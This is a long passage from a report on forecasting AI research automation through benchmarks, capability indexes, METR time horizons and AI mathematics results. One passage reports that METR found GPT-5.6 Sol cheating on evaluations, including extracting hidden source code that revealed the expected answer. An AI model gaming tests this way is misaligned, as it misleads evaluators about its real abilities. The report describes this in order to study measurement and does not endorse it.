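The slope, *α*, determines how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *α* is 1, a model should score 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared if other models connect their tests, for example by having taken both.

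Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully capture a model's capabilities. They chose it for simplicity, and it works quite well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variation on average. But Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

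The index also shows that the top ten models were close, within about 0.2 units of each other. The best available model was improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the ten were about four months of progress apart. For comparison, Claude 2.0 and GPT-5 were 1.25 units apart.

Epoch AI now combines 41 benchmarks in the index and also uses it to look for accelerations in AI progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The size of a step depends on the method's assumptions. A straight line on the index is weak evidence for the pace claim, because equal steps may correspond to very unequal improvements at research.

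### A second dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines differences in benchmark scores that the single number does not capture. In the data behind the index, the largest component accounted for about half of the variation. This is well below Zhu's 79% for the same kind of analysis, but Epoch AI used a broader set of benchmarks and had to estimate many missing scores.

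The next component was borderline statistically significant. Models score high on it if, relative to their overall ability, they are good at tasks that involve using a computer or acting over many steps and bad at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls this dimension "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

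Epoch AI discusses two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, and improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

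Epoch AI thinks Claudiness slightly favours the contingent explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and computer use and its models hadn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Epoch AI acknowledges that this is weak evidence, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The training experiments suggest an intermediate explanation, since training on one subject often improved performance on others, but seldom by as much as training on them directly.

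In a deep world, AI research skill should rise with general ability even if no developer trains for it, whereas in a contingent world it improves only if somebody pays for suitable data and training, so a forecaster needs to know what the companies are working on. Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on a very unusual benchmark follow the general factor, but outsiders can't easily tell what is unusual for a model without knowing its training data.

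### Creativity

Choosing research ideas requires some creativity, which most benchmarks don't test. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) combined 67 existing creativity tests and gave them to 83 language models. The tests cover six areas: brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, stories, figurative language, and humour.

One factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation between the six areas, so a model that wrote good stories usually also did well at scientific ideas. But overall creativity correlated only 0.62 with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and 0.55 with a reasoning test that uses letter sequences in made-up alphabets. Both are weaker than Zhu's average of 0.79.

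Some of the gap may come from measurement error, because the reasoning test is a single task and errors in any one test lower its correlation with others. But errors in the creativity scores are probably not the main reason, because scores in the six areas were so closely correlated. The best models also differed by area. Kimi K2.5 came first in problem solving but wasn't in the top five in any other area.

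In another experiment, asking 18 models to "be creative" instead of "effective" raised their creativity scores by 1.40 standard deviations, after adjusting for answer length. Turning on extended reasoning in 10 models raised scores by only 0.34. Creativity scores can therefore change a lot without any change to the model, which makes them harder to predict from general capability.

These results give some support for treating idea generation as a separate part of a forecast. But giving an original short answer is very different from choosing a good research project. Many of the tests relied on AI judges, and none required anyone to carry out the ideas to see whether they worked.

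### Predicting success from a task's demands

A general score gives the same prediction for every task of average difficulty, even if the tasks require very different skills. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead predict success from what each task demands. *Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026 (Cambridge Judge Business School, *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, 2026).

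The method rates each question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales measure abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five measure areas of knowledge. The remaining two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it contains. Ten easy additions, for example, offer more chances to make a mistake than one, but don't need better arithmetic. Having more chances to make a mistake is also what made ten-step projects so hard in the earlier example.

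Zhou and colleagues wrote instructions for each scale and had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. They tested 15 AI models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, and its 18 abilities make up its capability profile. For example, with only four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 would probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question demands 4.

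Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model to estimate the chance of a correct answer from the 18 ratings and how easy the answer is to guess. They measured accuracy as the probability that the program gives a higher chance to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average score for every question.

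| Questions to predict | Accuracy from demands | Accuracy from a language model trained on the question text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | much lower |

The two methods did equally well on familiar tasks, but demand ratings did better on unfamiliar ones, so the ratings seem to capture something about why models fail beyond the style of particular benchmarks. However, predictive accuracy on new benchmarks dropped most, by 0.05 to 0.11, for models trained to reason at length, which now include the leading models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop partly to a lack of very hard questions.

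The profiles also suggest why progress can be uneven. Larger models were stronger mainly in knowledge, while models that reason step by step were better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information.

In principle, someone could rate each AI research task on these scales and compare the ratings with a new model's profile. This would help most in predicting what an existing model can do, since the method needs the model's test results. To forecast when AI could automate research, someone would also have to predict how model profiles will change. Few of the 63 tasks required a model to interact with its surroundings and adapt its plans, so we don't know how well the method would predict success at research projects that last weeks.

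## Where AI models are strong and weak, and the case of mathematics

Most benchmarks test tasks people find difficult, so a capability profile built from them can miss weaknesses at tasks people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for such weaknesses. Its questions need no expertise, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

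### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Questions in a family need the same skill but differ in details such as names, word order or the layout of a picture. Each model tried every question six times, without tools. Kelly and colleagues used these attempts to calculate how often a single answer was right, and how likely a model was to make no mistakes in a family if it answered each question four times.

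The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but their chance of getting every answer in a family right averaged 86%. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on whole families, because the chance of at least one error builds up over a family as it did over the ten-step project in the earlier example.

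Models that failed one question usually didn't fail the other three as well, so a single failure usually didn't show that a model lacked the skill. Gemini 4 Carbon had perfect runs 80.5% of the time, close to the 77.4% expected if its failures on different questions had been unrelated. But different models tended to fail the same question. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three questions had 11 wrong answers between them.

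Kelly and colleagues had checked that all four questions followed the same logic, so the difficulty must have come from some detail that hardly matters to people. Thorndike and Woodworth saw something similar when one person's typical error halved between rectangles of 41 and 42 square centimetres. Success on one task is therefore imperfect evidence of success on even a very similar one.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in a picture, or miscounted objects. Many errors involving pictures would be expected, since 58% of the questions included one, but extra reasoning also helped much less on visual questions. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its rate of perfect runs from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

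People were least accurate on mathematical and symbolic questions (76%) and most accurate on visual ones (84%), the opposite of the models, which averaged 98% and 83%. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. This is a problem for anyone who guesses how hard a task will be for a model by imagining doing it themselves.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model had failed it while they were writing the exam. The results therefore don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, and the selection may exaggerate the reversal. But the visual weakness seems to be real. *HumanSightBench* (2026) chose 2,876 short questions about images because people could reliably answer them, and still found that models consistently did badly.

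Difficulty interpreting images is probably less of a problem in AI research than in most jobs, because a model can read experimental results as numbers instead of looking at a graph. Unreliability is more worrying, because a research project involves many small steps. However, an agent can often check a step and try again, which the models in this exam couldn't do.

### Time horizons in other fields

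METR estimates time horizons from how success rates fall as tasks get longer, and its original estimates covered only software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reused published scores from nine benchmarks to see whether other fields showed the same trend. It also looked at Tesla's self-driving software.

| Kind of task | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
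| --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | 50–200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
| Using websites and desktop software | 40–100 times shorter | about the same |
| Driving | measured differently | about 20 months |

The gap for computer use is easier to interpret as a delay. A horizon 50 times shorter is between five and six doublings behind. At four months per doubling, that is just under two years, which agrees with METR's own estimate of the lag. Driving, by contrast, was improving more slowly. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows 2.3-fold. Ord's lower curve for hard-to-check tasks could reflect either a constant delay or a slower pace, and these fields include examples of both.

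In some fields a time horizon means very little. For example, a question about a long video isn't necessarily much more work than one about a short video. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, and extrapolating from these results would give a horizon of over 1,000 minutes. The price of a freelance programming job also didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, which surprised METR.

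The estimates are rough, partly because several benchmarks had no record of how long people took, so METR had to estimate it. For benchmarks that reported only an overall score, METR assumed that success fell with task length as quickly as on its own tasks. It also suspects that researchers tend to build benchmarks for fields where models are about to improve, which would make progress look faster than it is across all work.

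METR points out that when a job can be automated probably depends on how quickly models improve at the last skills they acquire. If a model's ability doubles every four months at nine of the ten skills a job requires, but every 20 months at the tenth, the average across the ten is a bad guide to when the model can do the job.

Newer estimates come mainly from offensive cybersecurity, where a model has to break into computer systems. Peters (2025) found a horizon of 6 minutes for the best models in mid-2025, doubling about every five months. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 later reached just over three hours, and that the doubling time for models released since 2024 was 5.7 months. This doubling time is within the range that METR found for programming and mathematics.

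But the level depends heavily on how much computing power a model can use. When GPT-5.3 Codex had a budget of 10 million tokens, or fragments of text, to retry the tasks it had failed, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute sets a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a horizon. The institute has only six tasks that take a person eight hours or more.

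So fast growth has continued in at least one field, and researchers are running out of tasks long enough to measure it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It also warns that a model with an eight-hour horizon is more like a new employee working for eight hours than an experienced one, who knows much more about the job.

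### Why some tasks suit models

For the tasks that METR uses, three explanations of this unevenness seem most plausible:

- *Familiarity:* the task resembles ones that developers trained the model on.
- *Knowing the approach:* the model has learned about methods that would solve the problem, preferably in enough detail to carry them out.
- *Small measured steps:* the model can measure how good its solution is and improve it gradually, without having to throw it away and start again.

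A search for these effects in METR's own tasks found very little. GPT-5.4 rated each task on about 25 features, such as whether the model attempting it could easily check its score and whether the task required new ideas. If a feature makes tasks easier for models, models should do better on tasks with that feature than task length would predict. Across four leading models, almost no feature made a clear difference. Tasks that required only known approaches seemed slightly easier, but only barely and on only one of three measures.

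This is weak evidence against the explanations, because METR's tasks are too similar to one another. Nearly all are software tasks that a computer can mark, so any effect of automatic scoring would be hard to detect among them. GPT-5.4 may also have rated some tasks wrongly.

Changing one feature of a task at a time would be more informative. To test familiarity, researchers could rewrite ordinary programming tasks in an invented language and give the model the language's manual. The logic would be the same, so a large drop in success would suggest that models depend on having seen similar code. A model trained on mathematics almost always failed the zebra puzzles, which is already some evidence for this explanation.

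Researchers could test how much knowing the approach matters by giving a model a hint, as in the tumour experiments. In half of its attempts, the model would get a sentence describing a method that works. In the other half, it would get an irrelevant sentence of the same length. If the hint helped a lot, the model must have been able to carry out the method but hadn't thought of it. If only detailed instructions helped, it probably didn't know how to carry out the method.

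The effect of measured steps would be the easiest to test. Researchers could take a task with a scoring tool and remove the tool, or make it report only whether the solution passes. They would have to do this with both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, because tasks with a score also tend to be familiar from training.

### Mathematics from the olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is the best available case of a proxy that forecasters can compare with what happened later. In 2025 models were good at competition problems, and nobody knew whether this meant that they would soon be good at research. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, describes how quickly the answer came. The main events were:

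- *July 2025:* OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is for the world's best school students. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems run by Epoch AI, was about 5%.
- *October 2025:* OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mathematicians had in fact already solved them, but the problems were so obscure that few people had realised.
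- *July 2026:* Within a week of each other, Dmitry Rybin and Philip Marathon announced that two conjectures, 30 and 153 years old, were false. The Algorithmic Bridge counts both among that summer's AI results.
- *August 2026:* OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems. The tokens needed to find them would have cost roughly $2,000.
- *September 2026:* OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).
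- *October 2026:* OpenAI published papers on 372 open problems, which it introduced in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.
- *November 2026:* Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how prime numbers are distributed and was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

A list of solved problems can mislead if the problems are unimportant or somebody had already solved them. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website devoted to Erdős's problems changed 111 of them from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but that some of the solutions were years old.

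Binder therefore ranked open problems by how often papers mention them in their titles and abstracts. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The table gives the numbers for the top 300.

| Rank of problem | Resolved 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 | Increase in yearly rate |
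| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96-fold |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39-fold |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57-fold |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47-fold |

AI models solved the most discussed problems at least as fast as the rest, although AI companies may have put more effort into them. Binder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the previous decade. Some mathematicians had suspected instead that models were mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can sometimes be done by searching through many cases.

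### How well the exams predicted research

In July 2025, a forecaster relying on the historical rate of about one a year would have predicted that zero or one of the top 100 problems would be solved between May and November 2026. A forecaster who expected skill at competitions to carry over to research would have predicted more and been much closer. Using competition skill as a proxy would therefore have given about ten months' warning.

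But getting a number or a date from it would have been hard. By September 2026 a model could solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI's internal model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 major open problems, or 9%. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. So the level claim fails badly if it means that a model should score about as well on open problems as on exams.

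Even the 9% depends on which problems OpenAI chose. Leech and colleagues report a success rate of 45% for an earlier announcement. In August, as Willison (2026) pointed out, OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent money on without success, so outsiders had to guess. One comment at Understanding AI put the success rate at 1% to 5% at most.

The pace claim also fits mathematics poorly. Exam scores had been rising for years while almost none of the famous problems were solved, and then dozens were solved in a few months. This pattern resembles the invented ten-step project. The resemblance may be more than a coincidence, since a long proof also consists of many steps that all have to be right, but nobody has shown that this caused the jump.

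Some people also expected the unevenness to last. The title of Epoch AI's interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt suggested that models' mathematical abilities could be jagged for a long time. In the interview, Litt offered an olympiad gold medal as a good baseline for what models could do. Models can now solve harder problems, but a model that solves famous problems and still fails at nine out of ten others is also jagged.

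Mathematics may not be typical, since people discuss it so much because AI progress there was spectacular. A fair test of whether exam scores predict success in research would cover every field in which models did well in exams, including those where little has happened since.

### What carried over

The models' skill at competition problems carried over to open problems, although there seemed to be good reason to expect that it wouldn't. A competition problem has a solution that its author knows and that is short enough to find in an hour or two, whereas an open problem may be false or may need a theory that nobody has invented.

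AI models often seem to have combined known methods in unexpected places. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick, which is to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used this trick and two papers based on it to solve two problems that Sauer thought were extremely different.

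Most students in the tumour experiments failed to make this kind of connection without a hint. A model that was trained on most of mathematics and can identify which part applies without one has a large advantage over a person who knows only one or two fields well.

One of the most important October results also relied on existing methods. It showed that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a quarter of the region where they might have been. These zeros determine how the primes are spaced. Leech and colleagues note that the paper's stated contribution was to make two existing methods of comparison compatible, and they tentatively rate its originality as low. Even so, most specialists had not expected anyone to reach this result without proving the whole Riemann hypothesis.

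Of the three explanations above, knowing the approach fits these cases best. Small measured steps fit less well, because an unfinished proof usually has no score that rises as it gets closer to completion. Familiarity is hard to judge, because OpenAI hasn't published the model's training data, which may have included a huge amount of research-level mathematics. Binder calls mathematical skill largely a side effect of companies building models for programming and other profitable work. He may be right about why companies spend the money, but the models could still have become good at mathematics by practising it.

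### Proof checkers and large teams of agents

Mathematics has an advantage over nearly every other science because a computer can check a finished proof. The proof is usually written in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts it only if every step follows. If the models had found their proofs by making thousands of guesses and using Lean to reject the bad ones, the results would be a poor guide to fields without such a checker.

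The models don't seem to have found most of their results by writing many attempts in Lean. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model wrote the Lean versions of the ten August results only after it had found the arguments and people had helped turn them into papers. In October, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Binder estimates that solving a problem cost about $110 in computing on average, based on nine problems, and that writing a proof in Lean cost about $940, based on 49. Solving could hardly have cost so much less if it had involved many attempts in Lean.

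Automatic checks may still have mattered a lot in training, by teaching the models to reason well without them. If so, it is more likely that such training also helps with tasks that are hard to check. Yin and colleagues found some transfer of this kind from mathematics to conversation, though in much smaller models.

Checkers also help people decide which proofs to believe. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for difficult mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes open problems that don't need a proof checker, because an ordinary program can check any proposed solution, for example by testing whether a grid of numbers has the required pattern. AI research has nothing quite like this. A training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and the only way to find out may be an expensive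 experiment.

Large teams of agents mattered less than the Navier–Stokes result suggested. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for that problem, and Binder puts the cost at $2.7 million, more than 20,000 times the average of the nine cheaper solutions. But Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues say each took about three hours of ordinary computing on average. The zeta function result was an exception and probably took much more.

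These costs leave out the problems the model failed to solve. If each of those cost as much as a solved one, the true cost of a result was about eleven times higher. For Binder's average problem, that would be around $1,200, which is still very little compared with the roughly four months of full-time work that Binder estimates a mathematics paper takes.

### Solving and understanding

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, September 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accepted that models could solve major problems, but objected that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for the real aim of understanding the structures the problems are about.

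When a person solved a famous problem, the solution was a reliable sign of new insight. The solver had usually spent years developing ideas, which other mathematicians then studied and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that models will produce true-or-false answers faster than anyone can absorb them. A model's solution may be a less reliable sign of new insight, just as a test score may be a less reliable sign of ability when someone has practised for the test.

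However, it may not mean much less. Leech and colleagues found four other papers in the October release that cite the zeta function result. Another paper in the release, on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results from the release. The model can therefore build on its own discoveries, which requires at least some of what we normally call understanding.

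Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians' idea of understanding has changed before. For example, they accept a classification of certain algebraic structures whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one of them can fully understand. Nguyen expects that groups of mathematicians will likewise interpret what AI systems produce. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) is confident that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 solutions could do many new things with them, some practical, but notes that people could also leave the understanding to AI models.

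How much this matters for AI research depends on its purpose. A company can use a training method that makes its models better even if nobody knows why it works. Alignment researchers have less freedom to do this. A method that makes a model look well behaved in every test may only have taught it to pass the tests, and researchers need some understanding of what the method did to tell whether that happened.

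A larger gap is that the results in mathematics provide very little evidence about whether models can choose which questions to work on. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems that mathematicians had already stated precisely and judged worth solving, in some cases after a century of work on related questions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel treats progress in mathematics as a major reason to expect rapid progress in AI research, but AI researchers have no such list of problems. Much of their work is deciding which of many vague ideas to test with experiments.

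## Controlled tests on AI research tasks

Researchers can test models on AI research more directly by giving models and human experts the same piece of research work and comparing the results. METR has run many of the best-known tests of this kind. Forecasters mostly use these tests for one number, the time horizon.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure because benchmark scores said so little about practical ability. The calculation has three steps:

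1. METR pays people with relevant expertise to attempt each task. The average time of those who succeed is the task's length.
2. The model attempts the same tasks, and METR records whether it succeeds.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the curve is

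chance of success = σ(*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

where σ is the same function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The slope, *β*, determines how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles. A task exactly as long as the horizon makes the bracket zero, which gives a 50% chance.

METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. These two points imply a slope of about 0.4 and determine the rest of the curve.

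| Length of task for a person | Implied chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

With a 50% horizon of nearly five hours, the model would still fail almost three in ten of the one-hour tasks, so it can't be trusted with every task shorter than its horizon. It would also complete a third of the 16-hour tasks, which could be very useful if the results are easy to check. The choice of success rate can change which model looks better. Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon that METR had published at the time, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes.

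The curve can also fit badly. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at nearly 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed every task of two to four hours, and a smooth curve can't drop from 60% to zero that abruptly, so the failures lowered the estimate for shorter tasks too. Only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most for the leading models, so a developer could lengthen a model's horizon considerably by training it on similar problems.

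### Errors in the level and errors in the pace

As models improved, fewer of METR's tasks could distinguish between them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March considered this much too low. Cotra also doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, partly because the times humans need for long tasks are more often guessed than measured.

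*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* explains why the interval was so wide. An evaluator learns most from tasks that a model completes about half the time, and METR had very few of those for Opus 4.6. The model succeeded at 94% of tasks lasting between 16 minutes and about an hour, so its 98% success rate on the 82 tasks under four minutes added almost no information.

The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to see how much these errors matter. METR counts only successful human attempts, so a task that several people failed after hours of work looks shorter than it should. Allowing for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were all faster or all slower than average by about as much as people typically differ, the horizons would be wrong by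 a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same amount moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. At the most recent estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months, even a factor of 2.3 equals only about four months of progress.

An error that grows with task length would be worse. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If METR had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and models would be improving faster than the chart shows.

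Cheating also complicates the measurement. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. An evaluator can count such an attempt as a failure or exclude it, but in either case the evaluator still won't know whether the model could have solved the task without cheating.

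### How the tasks differ from real work

All of these corrections concern how well METR measures performance on its own tasks. Forecasters also need to know how similar the tasks are to research. They differ from it in several ways:

- Nearly all of them are about programming or AI research, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes, and most have a score that a computer can work out.
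- The instructions are fairly complete, and nobody changes the goal halfway through.
- The model works alone. It doesn't have to persuade colleagues, wait for them or find out what they already know.
- A mistake usually costs only time, whereas a mistake in a large training run can waste a lot of computing power.
- The people METR times are new to the code they are working on.

The last difference is large. Kwa and colleagues found that METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who normally maintained it. At that rate, a task that takes a contractor five hours would take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour. A company estimating how much of its own staff's time a model could save should therefore expect much less than the horizon suggests.

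Automatic scoring also accepts work that people would reject. METR asked maintainers of public software projects to review fixes by AI agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that automatic scoring biases benchmarks towards clearly defined tasks. Naam also estimates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI's internal records imply at 80% success.

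METR's tasks vary in how messy they are, so they provide some evidence about what happens when these differences shrink. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports the critic Nathan Witkin's observation that no model of the time succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. But Kwa and colleagues found that although models did worse on the messier tasks, they were improving at a similar pace on both halves. Even the messiest of METR's tasks are much tidier than a real research project, though, so the pace could easily differ there.

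Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models had to solve without outside tools. WeirdML's problems look more like AI research than the contest problems do, so the speed-up may not extend to AI research. This evidence is weak, because Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data to compare with and suspects that companies had not been training models to work without tools.

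### Two hours, eight hours and thirty-two

An older test shows how much a comparison between people and models can depend on the time allowed. METR's RE-Bench, published in November 2024, has seven tasks in AI research engineering, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip or predicting the best settings for a large training run from smaller runs. On each task, the starting solution that METR supplied scored 0 and a strong solution by an expert scored 1. METR compared 61 human experts with the best models of the day, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview.

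| Total time per task | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 2 hours | The best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts scored slightly higher |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high |

For the longer budgets, METR took the best of several separate attempts. The models wrote and tested code much faster than people, so they had usually improved on the starting solution before an expert had finished reading it. But they gained little from extra hours. They tended to keep adjusting the same idea, while the experts learned from their failed experiments and tried something else.

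These models are now obsolete, and their scores don't show what current ones can do. The reversal is still a good reason to be careful with short tests. Anyone who had run only the two-hour version would have concluded that AI was already much better than people at research engineering. Tests with longer time limits could mislead in the same way, since a model that beats experts over a week could still fall behind them over six months.

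### The November 2026 update

By mid-2026, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not use the tasks to put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

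Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new results on 20 November. They had added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and some that are hard to check. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold a year. The previous estimate of the doubling time was about four months, so progress on these tasks has not slowed down.

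A 40-hour working week is more than three times the earlier estimate for Opus 4.6 but well inside that estimate's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Longer tasks were needed to show that newer models had improved on older ones.

Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because paying several experts to spend a month each on the same task would be very expensive. If the estimates are all too high by the same proportion, the doubling time is unaffected. But if the times for one-hour tasks are right and the tasks that METR puts at 40 hours would really take 20, then going from the shorter tasks to the longer ones takes 4.3 doublings rather than 5.3, and the true doubling time is about 4.4 months rather than 3.6. This error would be modest in a one-year forecast but larger in a five-year forecast.

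### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

The hard-to-check tasks are more informative about research than another doubling would be. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI models, and METR's researchers judged the designs. This task is hardly a proxy, since designing evaluations is part of the METR staff's job. A good design has to test something that matters, at a reasonable cost, in a way that a model can't pass by a trick, and no program can check all of that.

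*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting, says METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also says newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal reports both verdicts too, but the summary above them says no model cleared the bar.

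The verdicts are compatible if a design can meet the bar without being useful in practice. A design might be good enough to discuss at a meeting but not worth the weeks it would take to build. Alternatively, METR may have rated a model's designs as a group and asked separately whether it would use any of them. Either way, models have improved noticeably at this task in a year, but their designs have not yet saved METR any work.

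In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. METR (2026) had also used a set of rated conceptual arguments to test Opus 5.5 before its release. Scoring arguments is relevant to AI research because researchers spend much of their day deciding whether arguments are sound, for example whether a result supports a colleague's explanation for it. The skill also affects whether developers can build a good enough judge of research to train models with, because a model that is worse than people at assessing arguments would be a poor judge.

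Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who will soon become a professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

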